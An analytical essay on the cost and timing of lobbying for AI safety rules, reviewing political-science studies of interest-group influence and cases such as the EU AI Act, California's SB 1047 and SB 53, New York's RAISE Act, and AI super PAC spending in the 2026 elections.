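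The survey's measure of influence is weak. Stevens and De Bruycker counted a group as influential if its own lobbyist said it had significantly affected the decision and at least one other group on the issue agreed. The second condition guards against boasting, but lobbyists may still credit whoever was on the winning side or whoever they saw most often. The measure could also miss a group that privately persuaded an official to change one sentence of a law, because other groups might never know.

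*The people versus the money* (2024) also covers 41 EU issues and 183 lobbyists' answers, evidently from the same survey, but it scores a group's influence by the share of lobbyists surveyed on an issue who named the group as influential. Going from one staff member to 50 raised a group's predicted score only from 10% to 25%. This result is an average over quiet and prominent issues, so it does not contradict the 2020 figures, but it suggests that 3% and 70% make the effect of money look larger than it usually is.

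The 2024 study's main finding is that money and public support strengthen each other. Extra staff made a group more influential only if at least half of the public agreed with it, much as De Bruycker and Colli found for EU climate policy. Public support, in turn, helped only groups with more than about 20 staff, perhaps because smaller groups could not afford to publicize that support or to supply the expertise that officials wanted.

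Prominence is different from public support, so this need not contradict the 2020 finding that small groups do well on prominent issues, though it seems to. The news media may cover an issue heavily because the public is divided over it, and most people may favor a rule they have never read about.

The 2024 result implies that companies opposing a popular rule should get little for their money, while its advocates' money should go further. But it also implies that popularity helps only advocates with a fairly large staff, so a $200,000 grant to a two-person group may achieve much less per dollar than a $5 million grant to an established one.

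### What happens when the news is elsewhere

Surveys cannot show whether attention itself changes what money buys, because prominent issues differ from quiet ones in many ways. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer 2024) addresses this problem by comparing House of Representatives votes on ordinary days with votes on days when a natural disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting crowded politics out of the news. The study covers 666 votes from 2005 to 2018.

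To estimate what each member's district wanted on each vote, the researchers looked at political donors who lived there and had ties to groups that supported or opposed the bill. An environmental group's donors, for example, counted towards support for a renewable energy bill. Donors are richer than most voters, but the estimates closely matched the results of California ballot measures and opinion surveys.

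Members voted with their districts about 74% of the time. About $11,000 more from interest groups opposed to the district's position was associated with an increase of 8.3 percentage points in votes against the district. When other news dominated the day, the same amount was associated with an increase of 20.8 points, about two and a half times as large. Money from groups that agreed with the district had no such effect. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman from Minnesota, had said years earlier that if nobody else cares much about an issue, "the special interest will get its way."

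The 8.3 points do not show that money changes votes, because groups give to members who already agree with them. Ansolabehere and colleagues found no effect once they accounted for this. The 12.5-point difference between the two kinds of days is much better evidence of an effect, because the timing of hurricanes does not depend on the House's calendar.

Party leaders can reschedule votes after a disaster, though, and Balles and colleagues found signs that they did. When different parties shared control of the government, the majority party brought forward more bills that donors liked and voters did not. But the effect was about as large in votes that leaders had probably not moved, so some members must have taken advantage of the distraction themselves.

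This is the best evidence that public attention weakens the influence of an opponent's money, but its use to a funder is limited. It covers the few days when a disaster distracts the public, whereas a technical rule may go unnoticed for years. Also, a few more votes against the public's wishes change a law only when the result is close.

A policy can also get a lot of public attention at one stage and little at another, as Dodd-Frank did. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that business groups have the advantage in stages that depend on direct contact with legislators, while social groups have it in stages that involve the public.

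### Estimating pass-through

None of these studies measured pass-through, the percentage rise in an advocate's price for each 1% rise in industry spending. We can estimate it roughly by multiplying two numbers. The first, reach, is the percentage rise in spending on a particular fight when the industry's total spending rises by 1%. The second, the price response, is the percentage rise in the advocate's price when spending on that fight rises by 1%.

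Baumgartner and colleagues' results give a starting point for estimating the price response. In the type of statistical model they used, an extra dollar raises the chance of success less when that chance is low. If the balance of resources shifts against advocates so that their chance falls from 32% to 17%, the next percentage point costs them about 54% more. The results don't show how much extra spending by opponents would cause such a shift. If opponents had to spend four times as much, a 10% increase in their spending would raise the price by about 3%, and if they had to spend ten times as much, by about 2%. The price response on an average issue would therefore be between 20% and 30% of the percentage increase in opponents' spending.

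| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet technical rule** | | | |
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Price response | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Pass-through | 2% | 25% | 80% |
| **Prominent bill** | | | |
| Reach | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Price response | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Pass-through | 0% | 10% | 45% |

For the quiet rule, the middle price response is twice the average because Balles and colleagues found that opponents' money had about two and a half times as much effect when the news was focused on other events. The middle reach is 0.5 because most new lobbying money goes to larger matters, such as data center permits and military contracts. The low estimate relies more on Kang's energy study, in which opponents' spending barely changed the price. The high estimate uses Tullock's formula for a bill with a 10% chance of passing and assumes that companies increase their spending on every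 issue at the same rate.

For the prominent bill, the low estimate is based on Stevens and De Bruycker's finding that larger groups had no advantage on prominent issues. In the middle estimate, money has some effect, but less than half of the average. In the high estimate, public attention does not reduce the effect of money at all, and companies move their budgets towards the bill, as the tobacco companies did in 1998.

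These estimates are judgments, and another reader of the same studies could reasonably double or halve the middle figures. Pass-through on a prominent bill could even be negative if news coverage of heavy spending by companies helped the bill's supporters.

With an elasticity of 0.45, the middle of the range estimated for Anthropic, doubling revenue increases lobbying by about 37%. In the middle estimates, this raises the price an advocate pays for influence by about 9% for a quiet rule and 4% for a prominent bill. In the high estimates, the increases are 29% for the quiet rule and 16% for the prominent bill.

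Anthropic's revenue doubled nearly four times in the year to the first half of 2026. If the whole industry grew that fast, the middle estimates suggest that the price of influencing quiet rules would rise by nearly 40% a year, and the price of influencing prominent bills by about 14%. That would be a strong reason to spend early on quiet rules. But Google's and Microsoft's lobbying has barely grown during the AI boom, so the increase across the industry is probably much smaller.

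Quiet rules can still be a good purchase even when pass-through is high. If a percentage point costs $200,000 on a quiet rule and $2 million on a prominent bill, the quiet rule will still be far cheaper after a 29% price increase.

### Where AI falls between quiet and prominent

In the autumn of 2026, polls found broad support for regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive project, but *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

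Support was higher when the question described a particular kind of oversight. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

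These polls measure support better than they measure attention. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and someone who favors safety standards may not know how their senator voted on them. Navigator Research also found that people still ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress. Culpepper's argument holds only if legislators believe that voters are watching, and voters probably aren't watching most AI bills.

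Attention to AI is growing, however, and some of it is critical of the government. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. That result gives legislators some reason to fear being blamed for inaction.

How much public attention an AI proposal gets depends on what it covers. Whether Congress should override state AI laws is already a prominent question. The public pays little attention to how an agency defines a "serious incident", or how much computing power a model must use before a reporting rule applies to it, although these details may decide whether the law has any effect. A typical AI bill raises both kinds of question and is probably somewhat closer to the prominent kind.

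If the prominent estimates get 60% of the weight and the quiet ones 40%, the pass-through for such a bill is about 16%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 59%. With the same elasticity as before, doubling the industry's revenue would then raise an advocate's price by about 6%.

Party politics could greatly raise the cost of influencing AI policy. Rasmussen Reports found that voters clearly preferred Democrats on AI, which gives Republican legislators a reason to treat AI rules as the other party's cause, even though most Republican voters want more regulation. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, an administration that defended the existing policy cut the chance of change by three-quarters, a larger effect than any plausible increase in AI companies' lobbying would have.

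## Judging whether acting early costs less

When an issue first reaches Congress, few legislators have taken a position and neither party has adopted it as a cause. An advocate who starts then might spend less to gain influence than one who starts later, even if the AI industry stopped growing.

### Why the first advocate may pay less

An official writing a rule on an unfamiliar subject needs facts, definitions and draft wording. While only three groups are offering these, the official may read everything they send. Once 50 groups are involved, each has to spend more to get the same attention, and the official may already have made up their mind.

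The first draft also limits what others can change. A US agency usually publishes a proposed rule, collects written comments and issues a final rule. Courts often object when the final rule goes well beyond the proposal, so an idea missing from the proposal is hard to add later. After a rule takes effect, the status quo advantage protects it, as it has protected Section 230 since 1996.

Companies can use all of these advantages too. In an interview with ACES (2021), a center for European studies in Amsterdam, the political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff said that companies are the first to talk to the European Commission about new issues, sometimes because they raise the issue themselves and sometimes because the Commission asks for their views before anyone else's. Acting early enough to matter may therefore mean acting before people whose full-time job is to watch for new rules.

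### Lobbying in the first weeks of Covid-19

In March 2020, European governments had to make policy on a subject that hardly anyone had lobbied on before. *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* (Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk, 2023) used this common starting point to compare early and late lobbying in 10 European democracies. It found that timing was an important predictor of a group's influence. Starting early did not help groups that the new policies hardly affected in the way it helped affected groups. The researchers also expected groups with more staff to gain more from being early, and found that the advantage did vary with staff size.

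The timing data came from a survey in June and July 2020, which *Viral Lobbying* (Crepaz, Junk and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail. Groups named the week between early March and the end of May in which they began political work on Covid-19. About three-quarters of the 1,567 groups that answered had done some. Of these, 19% started in the first week of March and 22% in April or later. The groups also rated their own impact on political decisions from 0 to 10.

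The table shows what the book's statistical models predict for different kinds of group. The first column covers only groups that lobbied at all.

| Type of group | Chance of starting in the first week of March | Self-rated impact |
|---|---|---|
| Least affected by the pandemic | 7% | 2.4 |
| Most affected | 25% | 4.8 |
| Less than one full-time public affairs employee | 12% | 2.7 |
| Five or more | 20% | 5.1 |
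| Citizen groups and other nonprofits | 10% | 3.2 |
| Businesses and their associations | 18% | 4.0 |

The groups that started early were also the ones that felt influential, but this alone does not show that starting early gave them influence. A hospital association with ten lobbyists, for example, would probably be both quick and influential because of its staff. The 2023 article tests the link between timing and influence directly, but groups still chose when to start, and those with friends in a ministry may have heard sooner about upcoming decisions.

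Self-rated impact also tends to overstate influence. In 2021 the researchers asked how closely Covid-19 policies matched what each group had wanted. The most affected groups reported no closer a match than the least affected, while well-staffed groups still reported a closer match than those with few staff (5.8 against 4.3). Crepaz and colleagues suggest that affected groups may have won benefits that others shared. If the travel industry got a large rescue package, for example, shops could expect similar help.

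Small public-interest groups have few staff, and on AI safety they often speak for a public that mostly hasn't noticed any harm yet. A developer, by contrast, is plainly affected by a bill that would make it pay for safety tests. Parents whose child was harmed by a chatbot, or musicians whose songs a developer used for training, also have a better claim to an official's time than a safety nonprofit does. A two-person nonprofit may therefore gain little by acting early unless it works with people like these and can hire enough staff to keep following the issue.

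Crepaz and colleagues think their findings apply outside emergencies, and cite research showing that about 60% of interest groups had the same access to officials during the pandemic as before it. But governments had to act on Covid-19 within days, so groups competed over what a policy would contain, and rarely over whether there would be one. Most AI bills fail, and a group that lobbies first on a bill that never gets a vote gains nothing directly. The pandemic is therefore probably a poor guide to an ordinary session of Congress, though a good one to the weeks after a serious AI accident.

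### Lobbying before there is a draft

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, examined 19 lower-profile rules at seven US transportation agencies, on subjects such as bridge inspections and school bus safety. For each rule, the agency published a notice asking for comments before it wrote a proposal. Of the 133 commenters Yackee surveyed, about 39% said they had also contacted officials privately, most of them in face-to-face meetings. She then compared whether each commenter had wanted more or less regulation with the direction the agency had moved.

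People who had only sent comments had a 58% chance of getting the change they wanted, compared with 82% for those who had also contacted officials privately. The difference was larger for rules that agencies later abandoned (43% versus 84%) than for rules they completed (64% versus 82%). Early private lobbying may therefore be better at stopping a rule than at shaping one, but the figures for abandoned rules come from only 41 people and seven rules. Three-quarters of those who succeeded wanted less regulation.

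Still, businesses made up only 31% of those with private contacts. Public-interest groups, academics, unions and ordinary citizens made up another 31%, and the rest were government officials, mostly from state transportation departments. People with private contacts were 62% more likely to have given the agency draft wording. Holding a few meetings and drafting a page of text costs far less than running a campaign in Congress.

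Yackee surveyed only people who had taken part early, so her results do not show that early lobbying works better than late lobbying. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *The Lobbying You Have Never Heard Of*, studied the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, often just before they become final. They found intense lobbying there too, often followed by substantive changes to the rules. An advocate who misses the first draft may still be able to change the rule during this review, but so may companies that lost earlier.

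Besides the stage an issue has reached, the number of lobbyists working on it matters. In *Who leads the band?*, Berkhout and Hanegraaff analyzed lobbyists' meetings with European commissioners and their senior staff from 2014 to 2024. They tested statistically whether meetings with one kind of group made meetings with another kind more likely soon afterwards. Business meetings led to more business meetings. Nonprofits sometimes followed but rarely went first, so the business share grew as more groups joined an issue. Widening a dispute in Brussels has mostly brought in more companies, although advocates often hope it will bring in allies.

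Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, looks at influence rather than meetings and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He studied 56 EU issues through interviews with 37 Commission officials and 148 lobbyists. Citizen groups had more influence than businesses over which issues the EU took up, because they could tell officials what the public wanted. They had this advantage only when the news media covered them. Even if companies get the first meeting, an early advocate with press coverage can still have more influence.

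### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and set strict rules for uses such as hiring and exam grading. The draft largely missed general-purpose models, which have no single intended use and can write both computer code and cover letters. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked the EU to cover such models. France, which was then chairing the talks among member governments, proposed duties for developers of these models in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

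OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to put most of the regulatory burden on the businesses that use general-purpose models. By November 2023 France had changed sides and, together with Germany and Italy, was asking for voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The French company Mistral had started building general-purpose models that spring, giving France a stake it lacked in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because France chaired the EU talks in 2022 and the chair is supposed to broker a compromise, but France would almost certainly have been harder to persuade in 2023.

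The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Nobody knows what either side spent on this part of the law. The digital industry spent €113 million on EU lobbying in 2023, but that covered every subject, and the safety groups' budgets were tiny by comparison.

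ChatGPT's release may have done more than any advocate to get these models into the law, since the EU could hardly leave them out afterward. But officials already had definitions and draft duties to work from, much as Congress had Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a consumer bureau when the banks collapsed. Early work on a rule can help if an event nobody predicted later makes the rule popular.

The duties took effect in August 2025, after a long process to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code, and dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It left the duties on general-purpose models largely unchanged.

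Defenders of the law have had trouble being heard. The staff of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, held 84% of their meetings with businesses and professional associations and 7% with nonprofits, according to The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns for fairer access to lawmakers.

### A veto and a second attempt in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats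 in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Wiener used their work in his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

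SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It has no audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large developers fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not the amount it spent on each, so nobody can compare what the developers spent on the two bills.

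SB 53 passed in 2025, even though the AI companies were much richer than in 2024, when SB 1047 failed. It passed mainly because it required less of them. SB 1047 probably helped by making legislators and the governor familiar with the subject and by making SB 53 look moderate. An early campaign can therefore be useful even when it fails, provided the same people try again soon, but Kang's energy data suggest that they rarely get the chance.

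### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and an AI industry super PAC later spent heavily in Bores's race for Congress. Safety groups supported the bill, while technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Neither side's spending on it is public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53.

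| Bill | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, after the rewrite | No | 72 hours | $1 million |

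New York's bill kept its shorter deadline but lost the ban, and the fine was cut by 90%. Advocates won in both chambers but then lost much of what they wanted in private talks with the governor, so an estimate of the cost of influencing the policy based on the legislature's votes would have been far too low.

The act takes effect in January 2027. Since it passed, its supporters have been defending it against a federal government that wants to override it.

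### Federal attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption have tried several times since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The table shows what they offered people who wanted AI rules in each attempt.

| Date | Attempt | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws, added to a budget bill | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
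| November–December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | None agreed | Congressional leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband grants | A promise to propose a national framework | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze in a House draft | Audits of leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
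| September 2026 | Preemption in a Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Still under negotiation that month |

OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House wanted the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic, child safety groups and state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. State officials used public money to defend their own powers, so their part in protecting these laws cost advocates very little.

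The June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups opposed it, and Roll Call reports that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block a model's release. California's SB 1047 would have put a similar limit on developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

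Supporters of preemption have had to offer more each time they have tried to pass it. State laws probably contributed, because companies that want to remove them need 60 votes in the Senate and have to give something in return. If so, the early campaigns in California and New York also made federal rules easier to obtain. But public concern about AI also grew over these months and could explain the same trend. The offers have not produced a law, and a future Congress could still accept a weak federal standard in exchange for preemption.

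### The risk of writing the wrong rule

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The Commission's 2021 draft, for example, largely missed the kind of model that became famous 19 months later. Limits based on the amount of computing used in training could also become outdated. Developers now also improve results by letting a model do more computing when it answers a question, so training compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it once was. If such a rule turns out to be wrong, the status quo advantage will make it as hard to change as a good one.

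Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The EU lets the Commission change the threshold for the largest models without a new law. Reporting rules also help legislators learn what a later law should cover. However, officials who can update a rule can also weaken it, and if a law has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote to keep it.

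The risk that an early rule turns out to be wrong can cancel the savings from acting early. Suppose that raising a rule's chance of passing by one percentage point costs $1 million today, and that the rule has a 60% chance of still being useful in five years. If the advocate waits, a point costs $1.5 million, but the rule is better designed and has a 90% chance of being useful. Adjusted for those chances, a point costs about $1.67 million either way. If the price rises 6% each time the industry's revenue doubles, as estimated earlier for a typical AI bill, revenue would have to double seven times to raise the price from $1 million to $1.5 million. The industry's growth alone is therefore a weak reason to rush a rule that may be wrong. The case for acting early would also need an advantage from being first or a risk of serious harm in the meantime.

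### The risk of waking opponents

An early campaign might also bring companies into politics sooner. Companies that start lobbying rarely stop, so an advocate who provokes one into opening a Washington office will probably face its lobbyists for years. SB 1047 led investors and start-up founders to actively oppose state AI bills, and Andreessen Horowitz later helped fund a super PAC against such laws.

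A common remedy is to let opponents help write the rule. *Having Everyone in the Boat May Sink it* (Boerner, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show how this can backfire. In the model, two interest groups first bargain over a policy and then lobby over how much the government spends on it. If each group cares only about its own preferred version, neither values the compromise much, and both would rather the government spent the money on something else. If they are more flexible, taking part in the bargaining makes them more willing to support the result. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 looks like an example of the flexible case.

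Much of the industry's opposition would have arisen even without early advocacy. Anthropic's and Nvidia's lobbying grew fastest during disputes over military contracts and chip exports, which safety groups did not start. Berkhout and Hanegraaff found that nonprofits hardly ever start a series of meetings, so quiet early work with officials seems unlikely to alert an industry. A bill that threatens companies with lawsuits will alert them whenever it is introduced. This objection is therefore a better reason to choose early proposals carefully than to wait.

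### The risk of helping the largest companies

A compliance department that a company with 5,000 employees can afford may be too expensive for a company with 20. If the largest developers help write the first draft of the rules, they can choose requirements that they already meet and their rivals do not. Altria hoped for a similar advantage when it supported FDA regulation.

The state AI laws limit this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a small company could then train a dangerous model and escape most of the rules. SB 1047 also seems unlikely to have favored large companies, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. And if companies usually reach officials first, as Hanegraaff found in Brussels, advocates who stay away leave companies to shape the first draft. The objection is stronger against preemption, because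 a mild federal standard could suit the largest developers very well.

### Signs that a window is opening or closing

Most of these signs are public, and an advocate can check them for a single issue.

| Where to look | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency notices | The agency asks for ideas before it has a draft | The agency publishes a proposed rule |
| Lobbying reports that name the bill | A handful of groups | Dozens, with companies joining fastest |
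| Statements by party leaders | No position, or members of both parties as sponsors | One party adopts the idea and the other attacks it |
| The news | An accident or scandal that the rule would have addressed | Coverage moves on before anyone has a draft |
| The text | Officials are asking for definitions | Negotiators are trading whole sections |

Some crowded periods are predictable. *The Timing, Intensity, and Composition of Interest Group Lobbying*, a study of up to 25 years of state lobbying records, found that lobbying rises substantially while legislatures write their budgets. Business groups account for most of the increase, but even groups that the budget hardly affects lobby more then. An advocate with a small staff will find it easier to get a state legislator's attention a few months before work on the budget begins.

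Democrats are set to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that this could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. New committee leaders will choose their own staff and priorities, which reopens some questions. It is too late to act early on preemption, because both chambers already have drafts and every large AI company has a position. Fewer groups are probably trying to influence details such as who may audit a developer and what an auditor must be allowed to see.

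## Testing the estimate on the 2026 elections

The estimates for prominent bills assume that opponents' money has less effect when the public is paying attention. If that is right, AI money should have had little effect on the midterm elections of November 2026. AI was in the news throughout the campaign, and the industry's executives and investors spent more than in any earlier election. This is a rough test, because an election decides who will vote on bills, not whether a particular bill passes. But campaign spending is better documented than lobbying, because super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate their advertising supported or opposed.

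### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future started in August 2025. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The group wants light regulation under a single national standard. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as overriding state AI laws and defeating legislators who push for tougher laws. It backs Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams.

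Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later as a rival. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

Early advocacy may have provoked the creation of the larger network, Leading the Future. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says investors created it in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. This is one observer's opinion, but the timing fits, since the network appeared in the summer after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act.

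### What Anthropic's money could pay for

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with ties to the super PACs. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift can be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election, although many news reports assumed that the company was paying for Public First's campaign advertisements. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic revealed the restriction only after reporters asked whether the first gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

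The gifts may still have helped the campaigns indirectly. A 501(c)(4) may spend money on candidates if that is not its primary activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic's second gift brought the total to at least $100 million. If the nonprofit spent all of that, it could put almost $50 million from other donors into elections. Without Anthropic's $40 million, it would have had $60 million and could have put almost $30 million into elections. Transformer thinks the real limit may be much lower than half, but Anthropic's gifts would still raise the amount allowed.

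The nonprofit can also praise a politician without asking for votes. One of its advertisements called New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer the kind of leader the state needs and asked viewers to phone him in support of AI safeguards. The tax authorities may not count that as political activity.

### Where the $79 million went

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that White runs. The two networks accounted for most of it. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculates that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending, or about $3 million for the two networks, went to competitive general-election races.

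Lack of money does not explain this. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks held back because the public had turned against AI. But super PACs have good reasons to prefer primaries anyway. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who holds the seat, and the parties' own super PACs rarely spend much there, as Axios notes in *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026).

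The $79 million is less than half of the $180 million that, by Campaign Legal Center's count, AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the election. It excludes the nonprofits' spending on issue advertisements and spending on state elections. Meta and Google have financed their own super PACs for state elections, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). FEC filings do not always show who ultimately received the money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

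### New York's 12th District

The two networks spent $21.3 million, over 40% of their primary money, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for a Manhattan seat so heavily Democratic that the June primary would decide it. Leading the Future made him its main target.

| Stage of the 2026 campaign | AI money for Bores | AI money against Bores |
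|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $0.45 million | $1.1 million |
| Early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Final total | $19.3 million | $8.2 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and the early June figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The final totals come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes FEC data. They match Rogelberg's rounded figures of $19 million and $8 million.

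Other reports give lower totals for Bores's side because they cover fewer groups. Sataua's figure of about $15 million counts only Public First's network. The $19.3 million also includes groups such as Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. Those two had spent $2.5 million by early June, which could account for most of the difference. Sledge's $21.3 million covers both Public First's network and Leading the Future's. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, $2 million less than Sataua's figure, perhaps because the two counts used filings from different dates. By every count, Bores's supporters in the AI world spent far more than his opponents there.

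Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39.1% to 35%. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Lasher. That brings the total for Lasher or against Bores to about $18 million, nearly the same as the total for Bores. Tullock's formula would give Bores a 70% chance of winning if only AI money counted and a 51% chance with Bloomberg's money included. A narrow defeat is unsurprising at 51%, though the formula ignores the other candidates and the campaigns' own spending.

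The result made little difference to how the district will be represented on AI. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them. Bores would probably have spent more time on AI, but Leading the Future's $8.2 million did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat.

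### The case for giving to Bores early

When Bores announced his campaign in October 2025, some supporters of AI safety urged people to donate that same day and gave an unusually explicit estimate of what it would cost to improve his chance of winning. They put that chance at 20%, and the chance that he would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. If each additional vote cost $300 in advertising, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $188,000 a point. They thought launch-day money was worth 2.5 times as much, because a large first-day total attracts endorsements and press coverage. After adding about 10% for the risk of provoking a super PAC, they arrived at $85,000 a point.

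By April 2026 the same reasoning gave a price of nearly $350,000 a point, about four times as much. The bonus for launch-day money was gone, and the cost of another vote had risen from about $300 to $700 because Bores's campaign and outside groups had already paid for so much advertising. The race had also become closer, which kept the price from rising further. These are one set of supporters' guesses, but they are a rare case of someone estimating the same price twice. The price rose because donations would come later and add to much more existing spending, including spending by Bores's allies. The AI industry's growing wealth mattered only so far as it paid for the attacks on him, which may have helped him by getting him into the national news.

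The early price of $85,000 a point now looks low. Even on the generous assumption that all $19.3 million raised Bores's chance by 40 points, the average cost was about $480,000 a point. This is partly because super PACs pay more than candidates for television time. But a large funder could never have bought much at the early price, because only half of each donor's $7,000 limit is for the primary. A single point required 24 people giving $3,500 each.

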